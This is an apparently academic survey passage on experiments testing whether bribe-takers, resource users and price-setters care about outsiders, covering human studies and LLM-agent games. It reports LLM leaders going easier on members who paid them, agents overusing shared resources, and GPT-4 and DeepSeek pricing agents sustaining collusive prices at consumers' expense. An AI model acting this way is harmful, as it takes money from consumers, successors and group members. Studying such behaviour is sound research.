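In the cartel game above, nobody could bribe the observer who handed out fines. Bribery experiments study what happens when someone with that kind of power can take money. The briber and the person who takes the bribe both gain at other people's expense, as in a cartel with two members. But the briber usually has to pay first and trust the other to deliver, because no court will enforce the deal.

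### A bribe, step by step

The standard design comes from Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999), in *An Experimental Bribery Game*, which a journal published in 2002. The researchers paired 108 people at the University of Bonn for 30 rounds. We can call the two players the firm and the official, though the instructions called them player 1 and player 2. Each round went as follows:

1. The firm could offer the official up to 9 points. Making an offer cost 2 points, even if the official rejected it.
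2. The official accepted or rejected the offer. If the official accepted, the firm paid the amount and the official received three times as much, because money is supposed to matter more to an official than to a firm.
3. In one version, accepting also brought a 0.3% risk of detection. A detected pair lost all its earnings and stopped playing.
4. The official chose X, which paid each of them 36 points, or Y, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30. In two of the three versions, Y also took 3 points from each of the 16 other people in the session, or 48 in total.

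If the firm pays 6 and the official chooses Y, each ends up with 48 points instead of 36. The pair gains 24 and everyone else loses 48. Even with the largest bribe, the pair gains only 30, so the deal always lowers total welfare when Y is harmful.

In a single round without detection, two players of the same type would behave like this:

| Both players are | Y harms nobody | Y costs others 48 points |
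|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | No offer, X | No offer, X |
| Coalition maximizers | Offer of 9, Y | Offer of 9, Y |
| Total-welfare maximizers | Offer of 9, Y | Offer of 9, X |

The tripling explains the odd-looking last entry, since a payment of 9 points raises the total by 16 even if the official does nothing in return. A large payment is therefore poor evidence of corruption in this game, and the choice of Y is better evidence.

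| Version | Average offer | Rounds in which the official chose Y |
|---|---|---|
| No harm to others | 4.58 | 64.5% |
| Harm to others | 4.52 | 65.0% |
| Harm to others and a risk of detection | 2.93 | 43.8% |

Harm to others made no visible difference. With 18 pairs in each version, a rough 95% confidence interval for the change in Y choices runs from a 20-percentage-point fall to a 21-point rise, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The risk of detection reduced offers by about 35%, although a pair that exchanged a bribe in every round had only an 8.6% chance of being caught. Most participants underestimated this cumulative risk.

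The deals depended on trust between partners. Officials who received larger offers chose Y more often, and firms offered more after a Y than after an X. This pattern doesn't prove loyalty, since an official who wants more bribes next round has a selfish reason to return the favour. Both offers and favours fell in the last few rounds, when there was less future income to protect.

Firms rewarded a favour somewhat more when it harmed others. Their average offer was 3.30 points higher after a Y than after an X in the harmful version, compared with 2.16 in the harmless one. The difference is only weakly significant, but it fits the idea from the Stavanger experiment that people see a favour as kinder when it harms someone else.

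The victims in this game were firms and officials in the other pairs rather than outsiders, and they could do the same damage in return. If all nine pairs exchanged a bribe of 6 for a Y, each player would earn 48 points but lose 24 to the other pairs, ending with 24 instead of the 36 they could have had without bribes. The players were therefore in a large public goods game as well as a small one. Nobody learned what the other pairs had done, but a player who expected them to engage in bribery might have seen little reason to refrain from it.

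### Victims with no move

Abbink (2002), in *Fair Salaries and the Moral Costs of Corruption*, replaced these victims with 12 passive workers, who spent the session evaluating transcripts for another study. Each choice of Y took 4 points from every worker, or 48 in total as before. In one version, the workers started with the equivalent of 30 points per round and always earned less than the officials. In the other, they started with 90 and always earned more. Only the officials knew which version was being played.

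Officials chose Y in 34% of rounds when the workers were poor and 36% when they were rich. An official who disliked inequality should have spared the poor workers more often, because harming them widened the gap. The result counts against inequality aversion towards the victims, though there were only 12 pairs in each version. It doesn't show that officials ignored the harm, because both versions included harm to the workers. Both also included a risk of detection, which could have deterred the officials who would otherwise have responded to the workers' pay.

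Barr and Serra (2008), in *The effects of externalities and framing on bribery in a petty corruption experiment*, removed the active victims and the need for trust. Their 195 Oxford students each played once. A citizen could offer an official a bribe of 1 to 20 points for a service worth 16 points to the citizen. Making an offer cost the citizen 1 point. If the official accepted, the official automatically provided the service, at a cost of 5 points. Each completed deal earned the pair 10 points in total and took either 1 or 4 points from each of five passive "other members of society".

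The deal raises total welfare by 5 points when the harm is small and lowers it by 10 when the harm is large. A total-welfare maximizer would bribe only in the first case. Selfish agents and coalition maximizers would bribe in both cases if they expected the official to accept a suitable offer. Refusing a profitable bribe costs money, so selfishness can't be mistaken for concern for the public here, although it can in a prisoner's dilemma with harm to an outsider.

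Barr and Serra also varied the wording. Half the conditions used terms such as "Player A" and "offer", and the other half used "private citizen", "public official" and "bribe".

| Wording | Total loss to others per deal | Citizens who offered nothing | Officials who rejected every bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 5 | 6.7% | 0% |
| Abstract | 20 | 13.3% | 20% |
| Corruption | 5 | 20% | 13.3% |
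| Corruption | 20 | 55% | 35% |

With both wordings combined, larger harm raised the share of citizens who offered nothing from 13.3% to 37.1% (p = 0.029) and the share of officials who rejected every bribe from 6.7% to 28.6% (p = 0.023). This is the best evidence from these games that harm to outsiders deters bribery. But Barr and Serra changed several features of the earlier game at once, so we can't tell whether harm mattered more in their game because the victims were passive, the game was played only once or the deal no longer depended on trust.

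The officials in Barr and Serra's experiment seem to have taken bribes for their own profit rather than the pair's. Barr and Serra asked each official in advance which bribes they would accept. Once a citizen has made an offer, accepting it raises the pair's combined payoff by 11 points, whatever the size of the bribe. A coalition maximizer would therefore accept even a bribe of 1. Judging by the reported percentages, none of the 65 officials would take less than 5, the cost of providing the service.

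A welfare weight doesn't explain every refusal either. Two officials, both under the corruption wording, gave up 15 points by rejecting a bribe of 20, even though this saved the outsiders only 5. If they ignored the citizen's payoff, they would have had to value the outsiders' points at more than three times their own. It is more likely that they were following a rule against taking bribes.

In *The influence of wages on public officials' corruptibility* (2012), bribery harmed a charity. Experienced officials on low wages accepted 91% of bribes, and those on high wages accepted 38%. Raising an official's wage doesn't change what the charity loses, so a fixed welfare weight wouldn't predict this drop. Well-paid officials may have needed the money less, or had more to lose.

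### Does it matter if the instructions call it bribery?

In Barr and Serra's experiment, the corruption wording raised the share of citizens who offered nothing from 13.3% to 55% when the harm was large (p = 0.012). When the harm was small, the wording didn't change that share significantly, but the citizens who did offer a bribe offered more on average under it (p = 0.04). The wording made no significant difference to officials in either case. These results don't establish that the word "bribe" makes people notice the victims, because each condition had only 15 or 20 citizens. The effect of larger harm was 28 percentage points greater under the corruption wording, with a margin of error of roughly 37 points.

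Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt (2002), in *Neutral versus Loaded Instructions in a Bribery Experiment*, compared neutral and loaded wording in the 30-round game with harm and a risk of detection. They took the neutral results from the earlier experiment and ran new sessions in which a "firm" made a "private payment" to a "public official" who could permit a plant that harmed the public. Officials chose the harmful option in 32.4% of rounds under loaded wording, compared with 43.3% under neutral wording (averaged by pair). They also rejected 21.3% of offers, compared with 12.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise, and the effect of loaded wording on harmful choices could range from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 11.

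The two experiments therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Their instructions also differed, since "private payment" is a milder phrase than "bribe". Barr and Serra suggest another reason, which is that students asked to act as a business may simply play the part, whereas students are already private citizens and can ask themselves whether they would really pay. This could also explain why the wording in Barr and Serra's experiment affected players in the role of citizen more than those in the role of official.

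People who offer bribes and people who accept them may also respond differently to victims. *Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior* (Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis, 2026) describes an experiment by Levati and Nardi in which citizens offered fewer bribes when victims could communicate, but officials did not accept significantly fewer.

### Lying together at the experimenter's expense

Partners can also take money from someone outside the game without bribing anyone. In Weisel and Shalvi (2015), *The collaborative roots of corruption*, one player privately rolled a die and reported the number. The partner saw the report, rolled privately and reported a number. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number of euros; otherwise, they earned nothing.

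If pairs reported their die rolls honestly, they would report a match one time in six (16.7%). Actual pairs reported a match 81.5% of the time, compared with 55% for people who made both rolls alone. Weisel and Shalvi concluded that collaboration encourages dishonesty, but a successful lie also paid a pair twice as much in total, since both partners received the full amount.

Varying which player gained gives better evidence that a partner's gain affected lying. When the second player received €1 regardless of the result, pairs still reported 8.3 matches in 20 rounds, compared with the 3.3 expected from honest players. Second players were evidently willing to lie when only their partner gained. Fixing the first player's pay instead reduced matches by about as much as fixing the second player's, even though the second player could still profit from lying, so some of the lying must have depended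 on the partner's gain.

This is a poor test of concern for outsiders, though. The money came from the research budget, so lying moved euros from the experimenter to the players without changing the total. A total-welfare maximizer who counts the experimenter's euros like anyone else's would be indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Someone who refused to lie was probably following a rule about honesty. To test concern for the victim, a researcher could tell the players that a charity will lose €3 for every euro they earn, and then take that money from the charity.

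### Paying the person who punishes

The official in the earlier game, player 2, could grant a favour, but under neutral wording had not been entrusted with any duty. Muthukrishna, Francois, Pourahmadi and colleagues (2017), in *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire*, added such a duty to a public goods game by letting a leader punish players who put too little into the pool. In the bribery version, players could also offer the leader money. The leader could accept a player's payment, punish that player or do neither, so a player whose bribe was accepted could not be punished.

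Contributions to the shared pool fell by 25% when leaders could take bribes. Leaders with more power to punish usually sustain more cooperation, but they reduced contributions when bribery was possible. Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, explains that a leader can earn more from several small bribes than from a share of the pool. He describes bribery as cooperation between two people that undermines cooperation in a larger group.

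Making the payments public raised contributions when the pool paid well or the leader was powerful, though not to the level seen without bribery. When the pool paid poorly and the leader was weak, disclosure had no effect or lowered contributions further. Muthukrishna suggests that people can learn from disclosure that everyone else is paying, and how much.

Everyone in the group loses when contributions fall, so the people harmed were again active players. The game therefore measures how well a leader serves a group whose members can all pay for favours. It doesn't test how the leader would treat someone with no money to offer and no contribution to withhold.

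### Language models as bribable leaders

In November 2026, Baltaji and Varshney's *When Transparency Backfires* adapted the leader game for LLM agents. They ran 4,320 games, with either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 playing every role. Each group had a leader and four members, who each received 10 points per round for 15 rounds. Each point in the pool returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to every player, depending on the game. The leader could impose fines, which destroyed points.

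In some games, members could also offer points to the leader or to one another, with a short note attached. Unlike in the human experiment, the leader could take a payment and still fine the payer. In other games, a scripted member contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point every round. Members either could not see one another's choices or saw all contributions, fines, offers to the leader and the leader's replies.

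The leader was told to pursue its own earnings, to raise the group's earnings as well, or to put the group first if the two conflicted. The table gives the group's average earnings per round, with hidden choices before the slash and disclosed choices after it. A group would earn 50 with no contributions and no fines, and an average of 125 if everyone contributed everything.

| Model and leader's aim | Fines only | Payments allowed | Payments and scripted free rider |
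|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own earnings | 92.5 / 98.4 | 84.7 / 78.5 | 72.2 / 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own and group | 84.8 / 88.6 | 79.7 / 78.5 | 66.7 / 58.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, group first | 97.2 / 98.3 | 91.8 / 90.0 | 74.7 / 72.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own earnings | 83.3 / 81.8 | 73.7 / 76.5 | 60.7 / 58.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own and group | 75.1 / 74.1 | 72.4 / 73.0 | 60.2 / 56.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, group first | 65.6 / 70.0 | 63.2 / 69.0 | 61.5 / 56.2 |

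Allowing payments significantly lowered earnings in all the GPT-5.6 Luna groups, but in the Claude Haiku 5.5 groups it did so only under self-interested leaders. Under self-interested GPT-5.6 Luna leaders, members' average contributions fell from 7.5 to 6.3 points when choices were hidden and from 8.1 to 4.9 when they were disclosed.

GPT-5.6 Luna leaders gave smaller fines to members who offered them payments. When choices were hidden, the average fine from self-interested leaders for contributing nothing was 7.7 points if the member offered no payment and 1.8 if the member offered one. For leaders told to put the group first, the averages were 2.3 without an offer and 0.7 with one. Claude Haiku 5.5 members rarely offered to pay their leaders. Their groups lost points in other ways, including through heavy fines that often failed to raise contributions enough to make up for the fines.

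Bribes probably don't explain the whole fall in contributions. With choices hidden, GPT-5.6 Luna members offered self-interested leaders about 0.05 points per round on average. Since the smallest offer was 1 point, at most one choice in 20 included an offer. Even if every member making an offer had contributed nothing instead of 7.5 points, the average contribution would have fallen by less than 0.4 points, but it fell by 1.2. Members could also offer points to one another, and those points couldn't go into the pool.

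Without the scripted free rider, disclosure significantly lowered earnings under self-interested GPT-5.6 Luna leaders and significantly raised them under Claude Haiku 5.5 leaders who put the group first. The other four changes were not significant. With the free rider present, disclosure lowered earnings in all six cases, five of them significantly. In these games, GPT-5.6 Luna members offered their leaders 9 to 16 times as much under disclosure as when choices were hidden. They may have been copying the free rider, or reacting to seeing a leader let it go unpunished. The researchers disclosed the free rider's behavior and the leader's response together, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

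A leader's values are hard to infer from these games. Every prompt ended by telling the model to maximize its own total earnings, even when an earlier line told the leader to put the group first, so a self-interested leader that took payments was following instructions. Low fines can also serve the group, because fines destroy points and help only if they raise later contributions. The gap in fines between members who paid the leader and those who didn't is more suspicious, but members chose whether to pay, and some may have won leniency with a promise in the attached note.

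### Separating the reasons for refusing

People may turn down a bribe because they care about the victims, because a rule forbids it, or because they fear getting caught. Researchers can remove that fear by running the game without a penalty, or measure its effect by adding one. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026) adds a penalty to a game with a passive victim by including a monitor who can pay to report bribery.

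A researcher could separate the other reasons by using Barr and Serra's payoffs without any penalty for the official and adding a version in which the bribe harms nobody. If a citizen offers 10 points, accepting earns the official 5 and the citizen 6.

| Official | Others lose nothing | Others lose 5 | Others lose 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent or coalition maximizer | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
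| Total-welfare maximizer | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Agent that refuses to harm outsiders | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Agent that refuses all bribes | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

An offer of 4 points in the harmless version then separates the first two types. By accepting, the official would lose 1 point and the citizen would gain 12, so the coalition maximizer accepts and the selfish agent refuses.

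The harmless version matters most for language models, which might refuse as soon as they read the word "bribe", whatever the payoffs. Another version could test whether the official's role matters by adding a sentence to the instructions saying that the outsiders pay the official's wage and rely on the official to protect their interests. Every payoff would stay the same. An official who accepts the bribe without the added sentence but refuses it with the sentence is responding to the duty, since the bribe costs the outsiders the same amount either way.

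## What changes when the outsiders are future users of a resource?

Future users of a resource arrive after the decisions that harm them, whereas the victims of a bribe lose their money in the same round as the deal. If today's fishing crews empty a lake, the next crews lose their catch and can't bargain with or punish the crews that have already left.

### A pool that refills for the next group

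In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) modeled this situation as the intergenerational goods game. Five people, called a generation, share a pool of 100 units, and each can take between 0 and 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills to 100 for five new people. If they take more, every later generation gets nothing. In the basic version, each generation has an 80% chance of being followed by another.

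If that chance is δ and every generation takes exactly 50 units, the expected total is 50 + 50δ + 50δ² + …, which equals 50/(1 − δ). If the first generation takes everything, the total is 100. Restraint therefore gives a higher expected total whenever δ is above 1/2. At δ = 0.8, the expected total is 250 units instead of 100.

A coalition maximizer takes all 100 at any value of δ, because its own generation then gets 100 instead of 50. A selfish member also takes the maximum of 20. The game can therefore separate both types from a total-welfare maximizer, but not from each other. At δ = 0.8, a total-welfare maximizer deciding for its whole generation would leave half the pool even if it expected the next generation to take everything, since 50 + 0.8 × 100 = 130.

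The researchers recruited Americans online and started 20 pools in each version. When members chose individually, 68% took 10 units or less, but of the 18 pools whose games continued to a second generation, only 4 had survived the first. None was still full by the fourth generation. In another version, each member voted on how much everyone should take, and the median vote applied to all five. All 20 of those pools lasted until their games ended.

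Voting worked partly because it let a majority save the pool. Suppose each of the five members independently chooses 10 with a probability of 68% and 20 otherwise. When members act individually, all five must choose 10 to save the pool, which happens 15% of the time. Under voting, only three need to choose 10, and at least three do so 81% of the time. The same people can therefore save or exhaust the pool depending on the rule, so its survival is a poor measure of their concern for successors. Voting also changed behaviour, with 88% of members voting for 10 or less.

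### How much concern does restraint require?

Hauser and colleagues also ran the voting game with a lower chance of another generation and with a lower safe limit. The last column of the table gives a threshold for b, the weight a voter puts on successors' payoffs. A voter who values contemporaries fully (a = 1) and expects later generations to stay within the limit would choose restraint if b is above this threshold.

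| Chance of another generation | Safe limit | Units the group gives up | Expected gain to successors | Weight b needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 50 | 117 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 50 | 75 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 60 | 160 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 70 | 120 | 0.58 |

Voters with fixed weights should therefore respond at least as strongly to the fall in δ from 0.8 to 0.6 as to the fall in the limit from 50 to 30. But each 0.1 drop in δ reduced the pools' survival rate by 4.6 percentage points, while each 10-unit drop in the limit reduced it by 14.6.

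Pessimism about successors doesn't explain this well. If voters expected the next generation to take everything, the weight they needed would start at 0.63 and rise to 0.83 when δ fell to 0.6, or to 0.88 when the limit fell to 30. Those increases are similar, but the observed effects differed by a factor of three. People seem to have paid more attention to what they were giving up than to how many successors would benefit. *Data for: If future generations had a say* (Farjam, 2019) reports an experiment in which early users' consumption similarly didn't depend on how many generations followed.

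### Doubts about contemporaries

Someone who cares about successors may still take the maximum if they expect their contemporaries to ruin the pool. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, tested this with a pool of 60 units that refilled if a generation took 30 or less. Each generation was either one person deciding alone or three people who each took up to 20 units without communicating.

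Among people deciding alone in the first generation, 97.8% stayed within the limit. In groups of three, only 69.9% of people took 10 or less. If two members take 20 each, they exceed the limit, and anything the third leaves goes to waste. A total-welfare maximizer who expects this will also take 20, as a selfish agent would.

Bayle and colleagues also suggest a less generous explanation: some people took more because they told themselves that the others would save the pool. Either way, the single-decider version is the better test of concern for successors. Its 97.8% figure may still be higher than we would see in everyday life. Participants chose for the first, middle and last generations before a random draw gave them a position, so they had reason to imagine themselves as successors.

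A simpler game has no contemporaries and no sudden collapse of the pool. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (2021), one person per generation chooses between taking X tokens, which lowers the next generation's possible payoffs by D, and taking X − D tokens, which leaves them unchanged. If the reduction persists for n later generations, taking less costs the chooser D and saves those generations nD in total. Taking less is then justified if the chooser puts a weight above 1/n on later generations' payoffs.

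### Comparing groups with and without successors

People also hold back for the sake of their contemporaries, so a test needs a version in which nobody comes later. *An intergenerational common pool resource experiment* (Fischer, Irlenbusch and Sadrieh, 2004) included one. At the University of Bonn, 144 people in groups of three each chose how much effort, from 1 to 8 units, to put into exploiting a resource. Groups earned most when each member chose 3, but selfish players would choose 6 in equilibrium, so this game, unlike the intergenerational goods game, separates selfish agents from coalition maximizers.

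| Version | Average effort |
|---|---|
| No effect on later groups | 5.27 |
| Successors, slow growth | 5.42 |
| Successors, fast growth | 4.38 |

Effort was below 6 even when it had no effect on later groups, so restraint alone is not evidence of concern for successors. Adding successors reduced effort significantly only when the resource grew quickly.

Fischer and colleagues suggest that the payoff tables might have influenced people, since the fast-growth table showed the next group's resource increasing, while the slow-growth table mostly showed it shrinking. Concern for total welfare could also have contributed. Each unit of effort reduced the next group's resource by the same fraction of the current stock in both versions, but faster growth makes that loss compound. In a chain of four groups of total-welfare maximizers, each member of the first group would choose 3 units under slow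 growth and only 1 under fast growth. But the participants didn't know the length of their chain or their position in it, so they couldn't have calculated this precisely.

In a larger comparison, *When money is not enough* (Testori and Lo Iacono, 2026) found a clearer effect across two online studies with more than 2,200 people in total. Groups of four drew on a pool of 100 units for ten rounds, and what remained grew by 30% after each round. In some sessions, a new group would inherit the pool if at least 20 units were left. Having successors raised the chance of leaving at least 20 units by about 21 percentage points in both studies. A bonus for moderate harvesting had no significant effect on its own.

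Only the groups with successors received reminders of the 20-unit threshold, so the visible target might explain part of the increase. The threshold was also easier to meet than in earlier experiments. In the laboratory game in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020), three people with €10 each had to give up a total of €15 for the next group to get anything. Testori and Lo Iacono describe peer punishment as one way of reducing overuse in that game.

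### When the same users come back

In Testori and Lo Iacono's experiment, people in groups with neither successors nor a bonus were the most likely to take nothing in the early rounds. They let the pool grow and then quickly used it up. Their early restraint served their own later gains, even though it looked like concern for the future.

In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) varied this motive by giving some participants a 50% chance of passing the resource to themselves in the next generation. These participants cooperated more, except when they heard recordings of people chatting. The researchers suggest that the sounds made groups seem larger, which made people feel less likely to benefit from the resource themselves.

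The best-known resource test for language models also has returning users. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five LLM agents share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents choose their catches privately and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

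If the agents empty a full lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each on average, compared with 120 tons each over the year if each catches 10 tons a month. A group of selfish agents that plan ahead therefore has good reason to conserve, so a surviving lake is weak evidence that they care about anyone else. Since a collapse leaves every agent worse off, it is also weak evidence of selfishness.

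The best of the original models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, and many smaller models exhausted it in the first month. Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to poor reasoning about long-term effects. Survival improved when agents were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

Two reproductions support the idea that capability matters. In *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (2025), Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for the full year, while smaller models typically failed after taking more than 70% of the fish in their first harvest.

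By 2026, several models could easily sustain a pool among equals, though in a somewhat different game. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports detailed results for six models, five of which kept the pool going in every run when all four agents had equal power. When one agent, the "king", could take any amount after seeing what the others took, only GPT-4o still kept the pool going in every run, and GPT-5 went from succeeding in all its runs to failing in all of them.

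In surviving runs with GPT-4o and o3 that Borah shows in detail, the king took little at first and a large share only in the final round. Agents in this game also receive equal shares of whatever remains in the pool, so each extra dollar the king extracts raises its own payoff by about 8 cents and costs each of the other three agents 25 cents. A coalition maximizer would have taken nothing in the final round, so the king's earlier restraint looks more like an investment in its own later harvest.

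Other successors to GovSim have changed the rules or the resource. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents wrote and voted on their own laws. When a fishery was under strain, they readily drafted laws to remove members from it but almost never passed them. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), agents instructed to keep their own electricity running drew on a shared energy reserve. GPT, Gemini and Grok models all preserved the reserve when energy was plentiful and overused it when energy was scarce, even though they would need it later themselves.

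Even a change in the final round can be hard to interpret. In the resource game in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), total welfare is highest if everyone conserves until the last of 20 rounds and then takes everything, because nobody uses the resource afterwards. If a new group used it after round 20, agents that maximize total welfare would have a reason to leave some of it, but selfish agents still wouldn't.

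No published study appears to have tested LLM agents with a resource whose later users are different agents who can't respond. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) has generations, but new agents learn from the strategies of the most successful earlier ones instead of inheriting a resource that those agents might have used up.

### Doubt, impatience and poor planning

An agent that cares about successors may doubt that they exist. In Hauser and colleagues' game, later generations knew that an earlier group had left them a pool, but the first generation had only the researchers' word that anyone would follow. A language model may have more reason for doubt, since experimenters' prompts often describe people who don't exist.

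Agents may also discount the future, valuing a payoff less because it comes later. This is separate from δ, the chance that another generation exists. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish agents with moderate patience would have sustained the energy reserve, and that the models' behaviour resembled that of less patient agents. Agents that neglect their own future because they discount it may neglect other people's future for the same reason.

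Suppose an agent can give up c points now so that a later user gains G. Let q be the probability it assigns to that user receiving the points, and d the value it places on a later point compared with a present one. If the later user is the agent itself, it gives up the points when qdG > c. If the later user is someone else, it does so when bqdG > c, where b is the weight it places on that user's points relative to its own. Comparing the two cases can therefore reveal b if q and d are the same in both. For example, an agent has a b of 0.5 if it gives up 10 points only for a later gain of more than 12.5 for itself or more than 25 for someone else.

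The comparison also helps distinguish planning errors from a lack of concern for strangers. An agent that empties the pool even when it will need it later may not understand the consequences, so its treatment of strangers shows little about its values. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem statistically by estimating preferences and decision errors together.

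A test for language models could use a single decider and a pool of 100 that refills if the decider takes 50 or less. In one version, nobody uses the pool afterwards. In the other two, each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, with the same agent deciding again in one version and a new agent deciding in the other.

| Agent | Nobody follows | The same agent returns | A new agent follows |
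|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent or coalition maximizer | Takes 100 | Takes 50 | Takes 100 |
| Total-welfare maximizer | Takes 100 | Takes 50 | Takes 50 |
| Agent that ignores later rounds | Takes 100 | Takes 100 | Takes 100 |
| Agent that always conserves | Takes 50 | Takes 50 | Takes 50 |

A total-welfare maximizer might still take 100 in the last version if it doubted that a new agent would follow. Experimenters can make such doubts matter less by increasing what that agent could gain. If the pool refilled to 1,000 for a single successor who could take it all, even a 6% chance that the successor existed would justify leaving 50 units behind.

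## What do pricing games show once consumers' losses are counted?

Like the future users of a resource, a cartel's customers have no say in the deal, but they lose money straight away. Researchers have run many pricing games with LLM agents as the sellers, and in most they judge the outcome by what the sellers charge or earn. A formula usually represents the customers, who buy less when prices rise but can't bargain with the sellers or punish them.

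### The competitive price and the cartel price

In Bertrand competition, each seller sets a price every period without knowing the others' prices, and customers then decide what to buy. Most of these experiments have two sellers, whose slightly different products cost $1 per unit to make.

Economists compare the results with two benchmark prices. At the Nash price, about $1.47 here, neither seller could earn more by changing only its own price. This is above cost because some customers will pay a little extra for the product they prefer. The monopoly price, about $1.93, is what a single owner of both products would charge.

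Each seller earns about $34 per period if both charge the monopoly price and $22 if both charge the Nash price. But a seller that drops to $1.66 while its rival stays at the monopoly price of $1.93 earns $41 and leaves the rival with $20. Keeping the price high is like cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. It can be worthwhile when the game is repeated, because a price cut in one period may start a price war in the next.

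Researchers often summarize the result with a profit-based collusion index:

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The index is 0 when sellers earn what they would at the Nash price and 1 when they earn as much as a perfect cartel would, and it doesn't include consumers' payoffs.

### The GPT-4 experiment

Research on LLM sellers largely follows Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024. Garra (2026) describes their experiment in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Two GPT-4 agents played for 300 periods. Each saw the prices from the last 100 periods and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents couldn't exchange messages and didn't know the demand formula. The researchers told them that their top priority was to maximize long-run profit, and never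 asked them to collude.

The researchers tried two endings to these instructions. One told the agents not to take actions that undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and reminded them that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. In 21 games with each ending, prices were generally above the Nash price, but the profitability ending led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price.

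The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in finished games, replaced the agents' notes with text about avoiding a price war, and resumed play. Prices rose. This is stronger evidence than the original notes because the researchers changed the notes and observed the effect.

Garra repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1. In seven games with each ending, all at the same price scale, the average price was $1.73 with the profitability ending and $1.40 with the undercutting ending. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that automatically improving agents' prompts led to more stable collusion, which carried over to markets the agents had not seen.

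These experiments show that agents told to pursue profit can sustain high prices without being told to collude, but not how the same agents would treat consumers if they could choose their own aims.

### What the higher price costs consumers

To measure the harm, we need consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, calculate it with a standard formula. For two sellers, and with simpler letters, it is

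CS = (M/k) × ln(1 + e^(v − kp₁) + e^(v − kp₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, M = 100 is the market size, v = 8 reflects product quality and k = 4 reflects how strongly customers react to price. Each exponential measures how attractive one product is at its price, and the 1 represents buying nothing. If prices were so high that nobody bought anything, consumer surplus would be zero because ln(1) = 0.

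When both sellers charge the same price p, the formula becomes 25 × ln(1 + 2e^(8 − 4p)).

- At the Nash price of 1.473, the exponential is about 8.24, so consumer surplus is 25 × ln(17.47) = 71.5. Each seller sells 47.1 units at a profit of 0.473 each, and together they earn 44.6.
- At the monopoly price of 1.925, the exponential is about 1.35, so consumer surplus is 25 × ln(3.70) = 32.7. Each seller sells 36.5 units at a profit of 0.925 each, and together they earn 67.5.

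Moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price therefore earns the sellers 22.9 more and costs consumers 38.8. Total welfare falls from 116.1 to 100.2, because some customers who would have bought at the lower price now buy nothing. A coalition that weights consumers' losses by b compares a gain of 22.9 with a loss of 38.8b, so it prefers the Nash price if b is above 0.59.

That threshold applies only to a choice between these two prices. A cartel that can set any price would compromise. A tiny increase in the common price costs consumers that amount on every unit they buy, and it follows that the cartel's best price solves

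p − 1 = 0.25 × (1 − b) × (1 + 2e^(8 − 4p))

| Weight on consumers (b) | Cartel's best price | Sellers' profit | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.93 | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.86 | 66.8 | 38.0 | 104.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 64.0 | 45.3 | 109.3 |
| 0.75 | 1.62 | 56.2 | 57.5 | 113.7 |
| 0.89 | 1.47 | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 117.6 | 117.6 |

A cartel that gave consumers a weight of 0.6 would still charge about $1.72. It would choose the Nash price only if that weight were about 0.89, and a total-welfare maximizer would sell at cost. Two selfish sellers would also charge the Nash price in a single round, so charging it is not a sign of goodwill.

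Sellers that care even slightly about consumers should charge a little less than a cartel would, because the last few cents of a cartel's price increase add almost nothing to its profit. Charging $1.86 instead of $1.93 costs the sellers 0.7 and gives consumers 5.3, so sellers should prefer the lower price if they weight consumers' gains at more than about 0.13 times their own profit.

### When the price only moves money around

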